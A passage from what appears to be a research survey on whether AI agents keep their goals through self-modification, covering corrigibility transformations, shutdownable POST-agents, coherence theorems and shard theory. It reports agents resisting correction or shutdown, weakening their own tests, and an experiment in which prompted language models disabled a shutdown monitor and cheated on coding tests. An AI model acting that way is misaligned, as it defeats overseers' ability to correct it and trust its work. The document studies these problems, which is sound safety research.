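The reason is that discounting makes a loss of *d* at step *t* count as only γ^(*t*−1) × *d* at step 1. The discounted loss from the first agent's choices, including its choice of successor, is at most *e*, so *d* can be as large as *e*/γ^(*t*−1). The second term in the formula is the maximum value, because the loss can't exceed it.

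With *e* = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45, and it reaches the maximum of 10 at about step 67. A simple chain of policies, each naming the next as its successor, comes close to this bound. The first 66 policies always take the good action, which scores 1, and all the later ones take the bad action, which scores 0. Discounted to step 1, the total loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or slightly less than 0.01, so the first agent can start the chain and still count as nearly optimal, even though the loss measured from step 67 is the full 10.

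An agent with a fixed policy within 0.01 of optimal in every situation could never do this, because it would still be within 0.01 of optimal at step 67. Self-modification makes this possible because a near-optimal first agent can still choose successors that are not near-optimal when they act.

Errors in what the agent knows do not build up in the same way. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent that chooses perfectly but has a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With γ = 0.9, it never loses more than 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however often it modifies itself. If its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, the limit is about 1.65. The loss from an incorrect discount factor also doesn't grow over time. These agents keep choosing successors that are optimal according to their slightly mistaken utilities, probabilities or discount factors, so the error does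 not grow.

This is a worst-case result and gives no reason to think a typical agent would drift so badly. Whether the worst case is worrying also depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers really care a tenth less about each successive step, they have lost only 0.01 by their own standards. But designers often use a discount factor only to make the calculations manageable, and would mind very much if the system failed at step 67.

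An agent can start arbitrarily close to optimal and still have successors that eventually abandon its goal. This also counts against the idea that agents will protect their goals more reliably as they become closer to rational. A smaller *e* only delays the abandonment. In this example, reducing *e* from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds about 44 steps.

### Preserving a goal but losing the ability to learn

An agent could also become less able to learn by making changes that its utility function favours. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility–learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Like a Gödel machine, their agent adopts a modification when it can prove that doing so immediately increases its utility. The utility depends on limited evidence, such as how well the agent's predictions fit the data it has seen so far.

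In the main example, the agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups using the sign of a polynomial. It may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labelling of 20 different numbers, including a random one. An agent that keeps raising the degree could therefore match its data perfectly without learning anything that applies to new numbers.

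The standard measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. It is *d* + 1 for polynomials of degree *d*. Wang and colleagues consider all the rules that the agent's way of modifying itself could lead it to. They prove that the agent can be guaranteed to learn from enough data, whatever the source, if and only if this set of rules has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version of the agent separately isn't enough, because each version might allow only a single rule while all the versions together allow an unlimited variety.

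The proposed remedy is to accept a modification only if it reduces the error on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the agent within a flexibility limit chosen before anyone looks at those data. With high probability, every accepted modification then reduces the agent's true error by at least some amount τ. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest achievable error is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten modifications.

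The agent may gain utility by weakening the tests, so the tests need protection too. Wang and colleagues suggest making the tests unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to them to preserve the same limit. They do not claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the safeguard itself. This problem resembles the choice Yudkowsky and Herreshoff faced between one rule for everything and a separate, fixed rule for self-modification.

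*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion, that self-modification could make an agent resist later correction because human feedback would no longer generalise. This could happen, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. An agent that exceeds the limit loses a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but it may still learn well from the data it gets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do much better than such guarantees predict. Their proof that an agent will keep increasing its flexibility without limit also assumes a utility function that directly rewards flexibility.

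### Agents that accept correction

The realistic agent resists correction because it foresees that its corrected self will pursue something else. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent without this foresight can be easier to correct. In its small grid world example, the designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial reward function favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain tiles.

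- An ordinary reinforcement learner, which maximises the total reward it receives, makes the function reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.
- A realistic agent avoids both the user and the tiles, and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its present function but plans as if it will control all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles. It gets corrected and collects diamonds.

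Like the ignorant agent, the last agent might damage itself by accident. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) keeps the agent's foresight and changes its goal instead. Suppose an agent wants to reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and pressing a button elsewhere disables these requests. The direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 6 if it accepts them, since it may be shut down before it arrives. Pressing the button first is worth 9 either way because it requires a detour. The agent will take the direct route and refuse any request. If its designers forbid refusals, it will press the button, because 9 is more than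 6. If they reward it for each shutdown it accepts, it may deliberately trigger requests.

Hudson's construction has three parts:

1. The agent can refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing one.
2. Each action earns the value it would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused updates, whether or not it actually refuses. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses the action, and it cares about no later reward.
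3. The agent gets a small fixed bonus for choosing to accept updates, whether or not anybody requests one.

With a bonus of 0.1, taking the direct route and accepting is worth 10.1, compared with 10 for taking the direct route and refusing, and 9.1 for pressing the button and accepting. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and shuts down if someone asks it to.

Hudson proves that any goal that doesn't value goals for their own sake can be converted into a new goal that accepts updates through channels the designers have chosen. Until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal. The performance result assumes that the world responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it has. So an agent with an explicit goal need not resist an update, even when it fully understands that the update would change that goal. The realistic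 agent's resistance comes from what its utility function rewards, not merely from its having one.

Successors are harder to deal with because the basic version of the new goal might lead an agent to build a more capable successor that refuses updates, if the original goal favoured doing so. Hudson adds a large penalty for creating such successors, and also lets the agent refuse updates to its successors without penalty. Each agent then passes on its willingness to accept updates to the next. But the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create successors without this willingness, and Hudson doesn't try to give a general rule for which actions belong on it. An agent would presumably have to learn a good deal about a successor's goal to apply the penalty correctly.

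Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the goal in their prompts. The models had to solve coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed that they meant to cheat. When the prompt told them only to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, as the original goal encouraged them to. This is good evidence that models can follow such a goal when it is in their prompts, but not that they would follow it if developers trained it into their weights.

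### What survives without a stored function

The theorem about hedonistic agents depends most on a stored utility function. An agent with no component that assigns numbers to outcomes has nothing to overwrite with "return 1". The closest equivalent for a neural network would be tampering with its reward during training, since the reward is not used afterward.

The theorems about ignorant and realistic agents depend much less on an explicit utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that for these agents, changing the utility function is just one way of changing the policy. We can therefore remove the replaceable function from the model, let the agent choose its next policy directly, and keep both theorems. A realistic agent still needs to compare possible successors by a single standard. An as-if utility function inferred afterwards from its behaviour would not help us predict what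 it will do, since any policy, even one of accepting every modification, maximises some utility function.

The result of Tětek and colleagues is easier to restate because the proof never requires the agent to consult *u*, so the function could belong to an observer. For example, a company could choose its own performance measure and apply the bound to a series of models, each of which trains the next. The company would need to know that the first model's choices, including its choice of successor, were within *e* of the best possible by that measure, which would be very hard to check. The learning result can also be restated, since it depends on which rules the agent can reach. The "utility" that selects the modifications could be a benchmark score that no part of the agent represents.

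Hudson's theorem is about an explicit goal, but Hudson expects some of the benefit to remain even if training produces a policy that we can't usefully describe as pursuing a goal. Training on the transformed reward would always favour accepting an update over refusing it, and would never reinforce giving something up to avoid one. This is a reasonable prediction about training, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

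Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, go furthest in restating the question for learned policies. They study what an agent learns when a supervisor's override, damage to the agent or something else sometimes changes the action it chose. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route worth 10 or a long one worth 8, but a supervisor often stops it on the short route, which reduces that route's actual value to 4. Q-learning, a common training algorithm, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it. It doesn't account for the supervisor, so the robot learns to take the short route. The usual form of a similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually carries out next, so the robot can learn to take the long route. Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward can also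 learn to avoid the supervisor.

None of these robots needs a stored utility function that ranks outcomes, yet the first behaves rather like an ignorant agent and the others more like realistic ones. The robots have the same reward, and the difference comes from the training algorithm. Developers rarely train language models with any of these methods, so we can't infer from the robots which kind of agent a language model will resemble. Knowing what its training rewarded would not be enough to tell us either.

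## Whether consistent choice implies a utility function

The UDT theorems and the theorem about realistic agents require an agent to judge its options by a single ranking. A common defence of this assumption is that any competent agent behaves as if it had a utility function, because an agent that didn't would waste resources. If so, the theorems should also cover a sufficiently competent trained network, even if nobody can find a goal in its weights. The defence combines a theorem from the 1940s with some arguments about bad trades.

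### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that compares lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
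2. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

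If the axioms hold, we can work out the utilities by offering the agent gambles. Suppose the warehouse program's best outcome is shipping ten orders and its worst is shipping four, and we assign these utilities of 1 and 0. If the program is indifferent between shipping nine orders for certain and an 80% chance of ten (with a 20% chance of four), then nine orders has a utility of 0.8. An agent with incomplete preferences might refuse the gamble when the chance of ten is below 70%, accept it above 90%, and have no preference in between, so we couldn't assign nine orders a single utility.

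The theorem does not imply that an agent loses anything by violating the axioms. People use money-pump arguments to argue that it does. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Starting with one lump, the drinker will swap it for three, swap three for two, and then pay a small sum to swap two for one, ending up with the original coffee and less money.

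Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all four axioms in this way. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) objects that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. Money-pump arguments need further assumptions about how the agent makes a series of choices. Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity also assume Completeness, so his whole defence depends heavily on that axiom.

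### Every policy maximises some function

There is a much easier way to show that every agent has an as-if utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that, at least when an agent can't modify itself, any policy π is optimal for this function:

*u*(history) = 1 if the latest action is the one π would choose, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π gets the maximum score at every step, whatever π is. The chat assistant that is honest about medicine and flatters poets maximises a function that gives 1 for an honest medical answer or a flattering comment on a poem.

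We can extend the construction to self-modification by letting the policy include which edits the assistant approves and how it behaves after each one. An assistant that approves every edit maximises a function that assigns the highest utility to approving them, while one that refuses every edit maximises a different function that assigns the highest utility to refusing. So knowing that an assistant maximises *some* function doesn't help us predict whether it will protect its goals.

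Gandhi refuses the pill because he disapproves of the killings that would follow, and we could have predicted his refusal from what he already cared about. With the constructed function, we have to know what the agent does about the pill before we can write the function down. (If an agent actually stored such a function and used it to plan, it might well try to keep its later actions in line with π. But the construction doesn't require the agent to store or consult anything.)

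These functions also don't satisfy the assumptions of the earlier theorems. Policy fairness requires a self-modification to be worth the same as equivalent behaviour without the modification, and modification independence doesn't allow an agent's utility to depend on its modifications. A function that rewards approving an edit can violate both. The theorems therefore need a more specific kind of utility function than the one every agent trivially has.

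In the comments on *Why Subagents?*, a reader worries that representation theorems "prove too much" if everything has a utility function. John Wentworth, who wrote the post, replies that ruling out cycles seriously restricts behaviour. Both are right, depending on what counts as an outcome. Wentworth's example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. No ranking of the two cities fits both choices. Making the route part of the outcome removes the conflict, much as including the day of the week did for the program with a different rule at weekends. We can predict something about an agent from the claim that it has a utility function only if we limit the outcomes it may distinguish or require the function to be fairly simple.

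### Three successors and a missing preference

Suppose the warehouse program has three candidate successors:

| Successor | Orders shipped per day | Orders sent to the wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 |
| A-minus | 99 | 3 |
| B | 80 | 0 |

The program prefers A to A-minus, since A is faster and equally accurate. But it has no settled rate for trading speed against accuracy, so it has no preference between B and either of the others. This differs from indifference, because if the program were indifferent between B and A-minus, one extra order a day would be enough to make it prefer A to B. Thornley calls this kind of insensitivity a preferential gap.

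No utility function over the three successors fits these preferences. B would need the same utility as both A and A-minus, but A must have a higher utility than A-minus.

The gap could leave the program worse off by its own standards. Suppose it has chosen A on Monday, and someone offers to replace A with B. It has no preference between the two, so it might agree. On Tuesday someone offers to replace B with A-minus, and it might agree again because it has no preference between those either. It would then have swapped A for something it considers worse, although it found each swap acceptable.

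In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley suggests that an agent can prevent this by never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. On Tuesday the program has already turned down A, so it refuses A-minus and keeps B. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

More generally, the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if they are transitive and the agent can foresee its later options and choices. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could conflict with its preferences only if B were worse than A, and so forbidden, and C were worse than B. Both options would then be worse than A, and the agent would have foreseen this and kept A. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen has since developed this reply into a formal rule that protects agents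 with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

Gustafsson thinks it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on the past. Thornley answers that this hardly matters for predicting or designing AI systems, because an agent can follow the rule whether or not the rule is rational. This is a good answer. Many decision theorists don't regard Completeness as a requirement of rationality, and *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) cites Savage, Aumann, Bewley and Mandler as arguing against it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a weaker requirement, that there should be *some* coherent way of filling in the gaps in an agent's preferences. The warehouse program meets this requirement, since it could rank B first, last or between the other two options.

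The rule is harder to follow when the options are successors. If the program replaces itself with B on Monday, then B has to decide on Tuesday whether to install A-minus. To reject A-minus, B needs either the rule and a record that its parent turned down A, or a ranking that puts B above A-minus. So a parent that wants to prevent drift has a reason to give its successor either a memory or a more complete ranking.

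In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Stuart Armstrong discusses an agent that keeps track of its past decisions, but he doubts that a real agent could consult its whole history at every choice. The agent might eventually compress a long history into a utility function that fits it. Completing the ranking would save the agent some storage and computation, even though the rule already protects it from losses.

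### Wentworth's two arguments about subagents

Wentworth first argued, in 2019, that incomplete preferences can be stable. *Why Subagents?* compares an agent with such preferences to a committee that changes course only if no member objects. The warehouse program might have one member who cares only about speed and another who cares only about accuracy. The speed member vetoes moving from A to B, and the accuracy member vetoes moving back. Both accept a move from A-minus to A. The committee never drifts from A to A-minus, because it makes only changes that every member accepts. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options.

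Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that the committee would do better to complete its preferences. Their example involves two people choosing a pizza, but the argument also works for the successors. Suppose the program is equally likely to have A-minus and be offered B or to have B and be offered A. The committee refuses both offers, so it ends up with A-minus or B, each half the time. If the members agree in advance to accept both offers, they end up with B or A, each half the time. The chance of getting B is the same, but they now get A instead of A-minus, which the speed member prefers and the other member doesn't mind.

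The agreement may need some randomness. If the program has A-minus with probability 25% and B with probability 75%, accepting every offer would make B much less likely. The members can instead agree to accept a move from A-minus to B every time, but a move from B to A only a third of the time. They then get B with probability 75%, as before, and A instead of A-minus with probability 25%.

The rule about rejected options doesn't secure this gain, because it prevents the program from choosing something worse than an option it has turned down, and here the program hasn't turned anything down yet. The gain is also available if the program picks at random when it has no preference, instead of keeping what it has. With even chances, picking at random leaves it with A-minus a quarter of the time, and committing to accept both offers reduces this to zero.

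The program would therefore want a successor that acts as if it ranked A above B and B above A-minus, at least for these offers. But the argument depends on a forecast of which offers will arrive. If the offers to move from A-minus to B never do, the accuracy member has given up B for A and got nothing in return. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that members with different beliefs might not find an agreement they both like, and that the agreement may need to change as information arrives. They also point out that the members, oddly, plan ahead when making the agreement but ignore the future when they trade. They present the argument as a sketch that they hope someone will make rigorous.

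### Agents designed to have gaps

Some researchers think gaps in an AI system's preferences could make it safer (e.g. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, 2025). The most developed proposal, in Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), aims to create agents that don't resist being shut down. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent might prefer making six paperclips in two steps to making five in two steps, but it has no preference between any two-step life and any three-step life, however many paperclips it makes in each.

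Thornley uses "preference" to mean only that the agent reliably chooses one option over another. An agent that chooses between them at random lacks a preference. Developers can therefore train an agent to have gaps in its preferences by giving it less reward when it keeps choosing lives of the same length, while preventing it from observing or remembering the lengths it chose before. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested this method on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* extends the work to language models.

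In practice, an agent will rarely be certain how long its life will be. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| Choice | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) |

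An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips in expectation and allowing it yields 1.2. A POST-agent compares the choices separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at each length, so the agent allows it. This also assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Thornley thinks competent agents will satisfy this assumption.

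With a few more conditions, Thornley proves that a POST-agent can add up the utility it expects for each trajectory length and ignore how likely each length is. This gives it a complete ranking of the options it will face in deployment, as long as every length has a nonzero probability. The gaps in its preferences remain only between options it faces in training. The threat of being money-pumped therefore gives it little reason to want a successor with more complete preferences. If it wants help, it can copy itself, and the copies will have the same gaps.

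A POST-agent may still want a successor that lacks its neutrality about shutdown. Suppose a POST-agent that earns money has a 50% chance of earning $2 over three steps, a 40% chance of earning $2 and being shut down after two steps, and a 10% chance of earning $5 over three steps. It could build a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf only when the third step would be profitable. The robot would lower the chance of shutdown after two steps to 10% and raise the chance of earning $5 to 40%. The agent's expected earnings given a three-step life would rise from $2.50 to about $3.33, and its expected earnings given a two-step life would stay at $2. The agent will build the robot if it is free, but not if it costs more than about 42 cents whichever length occurs.

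So neutrality doesn't always tile, even though the agent won't give anything up to resist shutdown. This is because POST-agents violate Independence, which also exposes them to other money pumps. Thornley grants that this might lead them to modify their preferences. He replies that such modifications will probably be difficult and take significant resources, and that a POST-agent would choose the method that takes the fewest, even if people could easily notice it and shut the agent down. This is some reassurance about what the agent will do, but it doesn't show that the agent wants its successors to be neutral.

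*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) suggests that the conflict with Independence extends beyond POST. If an agent's preferences have gaps over a rich enough set of options, Independence conflicts with another plausible principle: an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. A designer who wants such gaps may have to give up one of these principles.

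Developers may also have their own reasons to remove the gaps. A POST-agent will steal $2 instead of earning $1 honestly, even if the theft makes it almost certain to be shut down before it can earn another $100. Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and developers could decide that the safety isn't worth the lost performance.

### Agents that change without becoming maximisers

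An agent can have a reason to modify itself without wanting a successor that maximises expected utility. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong describes an agent that wants its *expected* utility to fall within a certain range, perhaps because its designers were worried about extreme plans.

Suppose an agent wants an expected utility strictly between 4 and 6, and has three actions worth 0, 4 and 11. One action will be removed at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. If it waits and only 0 and 4 are left, it cannot reach that range. But it can commit in advance to choosing 0 over 4, 4 over 11, and 11 over 0, which gives an expected utility of (0 + 4 + 11)/3 = 5.

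These choices are circular, so no ranking of the three actions could produce them. Any strict ranking would put the agent's expected utility outside the range. The agent could also succeed by choosing at random, and it has no reason to want a successor that always picks the action with the highest utility.

The original agent's preferences are complete and transitive, since it can compare any two lotteries by whether their expected utility is in the range, but they violate the Independence axiom. The agent finds a certain utility of 0 and a certain utility of 11 equally unacceptable, yet it accepts an even gamble between them because the expected utility is 5.5. Pushing every agent towards complete preferences would therefore not be enough to turn them all into utility maximisers. Armstrong calls the design highly unstable and expects it to turn quickly into something else, so it is better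 evidence about where self-modification can lead than about how to build a stable agent.

### How strong the pressure towards one ranking is

Armstrong's *Closest stable alternative preferences* calls it "almost a theorem" that an agent which maximises expected utility is stable under self-modification, although the post lists many exceptions, including agents under social pressure and agents whose environment responds to their internal structure. Armstrong considers the converse somewhat stronger: an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is under pressure to become one that behaves as if it did. But Armstrong assumes Completeness here, which Thornley disputes. The pressure depends on how many related decisions the agent faces, ranging from none for a single decision to a lot for trillions. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues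 that this pressure exists.

The best argument that consistent choice implies a utility function is probably Wentworth and Lorell's, because it doesn't require anyone to exploit the agent. If a system repeatedly faces the same kinds of choice and can predict them well, gaps in its preferences will make it miss improvements by its own standards. A system that trains many successors could be in this position.

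London and Mohseni (2025) give another reason to want fewer gaps. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* proves that, under fairly general conditions, an agent should expect to gain by working out its values in more detail before it acts. For example, the warehouse program might realise that it minds wrong addresses when parcels go to another city, but not when they go next door. If all three of A's mistakes are next door, the program can now prefer A to B without deciding in general how much accuracy is worth. A parent could therefore approve a successor with more detailed values because it expects the successor to understand better what the parent already cared about.

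But sharper values can still be incomplete. London and Mohseni discuss the philosopher Isaac Levi, who allows an agent to choose any option that is best under at least one way of weighing its values, and who thinks some values may have no correct weighting. They add that some moral theories consider it wrong to trade off certain values at all. An agent that refuses to trade off a person's dignity against other values would count completing its ranking as a loss in itself, and favourable trades, however many, need not make up for that loss.

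The pressure toward a utility function is also weakest when a parent builds a more capable successor, which is where tiling matters most. The committee's agreement works if its members know roughly which offers to expect, but the parent usually can't foresee the successor's options. The parent can still pass on Thornley's rule, which requires a record of past choices but no forecast.

Even where the pressure is strong, it doesn't favour preserving the agent's original values. As with the robot that valued both chess and checkers, those values don't determine which ranking the agent should adopt, and its choice may depend on the offers it expects or even on a random number.

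## Arguments about agents whose values are learned dispositions

Most of the agents discussed so far have values that somebody could write down, even when those values are incomplete. Shard theory describes agents that learn their values piecemeal during training. Researchers disagree about whether such agents would protect these values, and whether they would eventually replace them with one fixed goal.

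### How shards form and combine

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of human values, and others soon applied it to neural networks. A shard is a learned disposition that becomes active in certain contexts and influences decisions. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations and grow into a shard concerned with friendship.

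David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), starts with a baby who happens to get a lollipop into its mouth. The reward system strengthens whatever the baby's brain was doing in, say, the previous 30 seconds. This includes some irrelevant twitches, but these develop little further because they don't reliably lead to sugar again. A tendency to reach for bright red discs keeps growing because it does lead to more sugar. If crying brings a lollipop into view, crying and reaching become linked. The baby ends up with a collection of tendencies that brought reward in the past, and need not have the goal of maximising reward.

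Leon Lang, in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023), separates two accounts of how shards make a decision together. In the simpler account, they bid for actions. Each active shard adds a number to the score of each action, and the network turns the totals into probabilities:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(*b*₁(*a*) + *b*₂(*a*) + …)

Here *b*₁(*a*) is the first shard's bid for action *a*, and so on. Suppose a chat assistant notices a mistake in its last answer. If an honesty shard adds 2 to the score for admitting the mistake and a shard for pleasing the user adds 1 to the score for moving on, the assistant admits it with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73%. In another context, where the honesty shard adds only 0.5, the probability falls to about 38%.

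In the more elaborate account, the network uses a model of the world to predict where each plan would lead, and each shard bids for plans that lead to the kind of thing that originally strengthened it.

An agent whose shards bid only for actions needs no view about the future. Lang compares such an agent to a deontologist, who does what seems right at each moment without thinking about the outcome. Like the tic-tac-toe table, it would have no particular response to a proposal to rewrite it, unless its training had included something similar. The argument for goal protection therefore applies only if some shards bid for plans.

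Lang takes no position on either account, and quotes Lawrence Chan's observation that shard theory doesn't specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. This is a serious gap because a decision about a successor could depend on these details.

### A parent with two dispositions

The numbers in this example are only an illustration. A parent has one disposition towards honesty and another towards completing tasks. It has to choose between a candid successor, which always reports its failures, and a productive successor, which completes more tasks but hides its failures. Each disposition gives each candidate a score, and the parent adds up the scores using weights that depend on the context:

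| | Candid successor | Productive successor |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty score | 1 | 0 |
| Task-completion score | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total when unhurried (honesty 0.8, tasks 0.2) | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Total under a deadline (honesty 0.2, tasks 0.8) | 0.68 | 0.80 |

When the parent is unhurried, it approves the candid successor, but under a deadline it approves the productive one. So honesty doesn't tile, because the parent is sometimes motivated to remove it. This failure doesn't involve Löb's theorem, since the parent doesn't need to prove anything and may know everything about both candidates.

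If *w* is the weight on honesty, the parent chooses the candid successor when *w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) is greater than 1 − *w*, which is true when *w* is above 2/7, or about 29%. The weight could therefore vary anywhere between 30% and 100% without changing the parent's choice.

But the weight has to stay above 29% whenever the parent makes such a decision. Suppose the parent considers the same proposal on 50 occasions, each with an independent 5% chance of falling under a deadline, and that the productive successor never switches back once installed. The chance that honesty survives all 50 occasions is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The parent's average weight on honesty would be 77%, so measuring only the average would be very misleading.

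Describing this parent with a single function that takes context as input, as we did for the weekend program, wouldn't make honesty any safer.

### Whether shards would protect themselves

The example leaves out foresight. If the unhurried parent could predict its behavior under a deadline, it would have a reason to prevent that behavior. Udell thinks people regularly do this, and describes it as their other shards acting while they still have a veto. Someone who dislikes their own egoistic streak may turn down a place at a top law school because they expect the environment to make them worse. Most people avoid heroin, even though they know it would be intensely rewarding, because they foresee that their other values would suffer.

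Turner applies this idea to AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a story about how developers might train an AI to value diamonds. Turner made up many of the details and doesn't present it as the most likely path to advanced AI. In the story, the developers reward a robot for approaching diamonds, so it first learns something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it". As the robot trains on harder tasks that end in a diamond, this rule develops into an ability to plan.

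The AI also learns to predict its own behaviour, since its later choices affect what it will observe. Turner compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when some are nearby. If that person plans to walk past a bag of pretzels on the way out, and forgets that the bag will make them want some, they will wrongly predict that they will leave without eating any. Once the AI can predict how further training would change its shards, it rejects any plan that would make it care less about diamonds, because it expects such a plan to produce fewer of them.

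For Turner, the AI's "successors" are the same network after more training, or a version that the AI has deliberately rewritten. Learning could weaken its interest in diamonds, or a new situation could activate other shards. Some shards might also push the AI toward rapid self-modification, which Turner calls an "internal coup". In response, the AI could return to a saved copy when it detects drift, limit how strongly each shard can activate, or block particular updates.

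This is the informal argument for goal protection, with shards in place of a final goal. It also requires the diamond shard to be active when the AI is thinking about changing itself. Turner gets this by putting a diamond at the end of every task, so that the shard becomes active in most situations. Language models learn from a much more varied mixture of tasks, so it is hard to say in advance whether their honesty would be active when they considered a proposed modification.

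In *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022), Nate Soares similarly complains that Turner's discussion of reflection amounts to little more than the claim that the AI will be able to tell that it has shards. Soares also expects the AI to learn to care about glittering things or about being near diamonds, rather than about the presence of diamonds. Turner asks why it wouldn't care about diamonds as well, but agrees that the diamond shard may be hard to form properly. That reply addresses which values the AI would learn, and Turner's post still lists as an open question how the diamond shard would stop other shards from removing it.

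Turner sketches how an AI might resolve conflicts between its shards through a "values handshake". Suppose the AI stops to look at some nearby diamonds and so misses a chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Both shards would do better under a policy of acquiring the distant diamonds first and looking at the nearby ones afterwards, so both would support the change. Turner expects that as the AI removes more of these conflicts, it will end up with a stable utility function that is active in every context.

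The diamond example is easy because changing the order satisfies both shards. Our parent with two dispositions has a harder problem, because there is no deal that both sets of weights favour. If it is equally likely to choose its successor when unhurried or under a deadline, leaving the choice to chance is worth 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.56 by its unhurried weights and 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.74 by its deadline weights. Committing to the candid successor is worth only 0.68 by the deadline weights, and committing to the productive one only 0.20 by the unhurried weights.

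If a third candidate scores 0.9 under both dispositions, it is worth 0.9 by either set of weights, so the parent would agree to it in either context. A handshake may therefore depend on whether a good compromise is available. Even when the handshake succeeds, the compromise is slightly less honest than the candid successor.

The outcome also depends on which shards take part in the handshake. Turner describes it as an agreement among the shards active at the time, and Udell expects planning shards to work around simpler ones that get in their way. An assistant's refusal to help build weapons could easily be a simple disposition that becomes active only when someone asks about weapons, in which case it would have no influence on a handshake in another context. The assistant might then lose the refusal without ever having been motivated to remove it, so the refusal would tile in the technical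 sense but still disappear.

### Three ways for a network to get a successor

How well a parent needs to know its own values depends on how it makes the successor. The simplest method is to copy its weights. The copy has all the parent's dispositions, including those that nobody has identified, so neither the parent nor its developers have to work out what its goal is. But those dispositions depend on context, so if a parent working without time pressure assigns its copy to urgent work, the copy will behave as the parent would under a deadline.

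Further training starts with the parent's dispositions and changes some of them. The parent doesn't need a readable goal for this either, but it needs a way to recognise harmful changes. Turner thinks an AI would be well placed to recognise them. It could read and edit its own weights, keep backups and study the records of its training. It could also try an update on an isolated copy and reject any update it couldn't understand.

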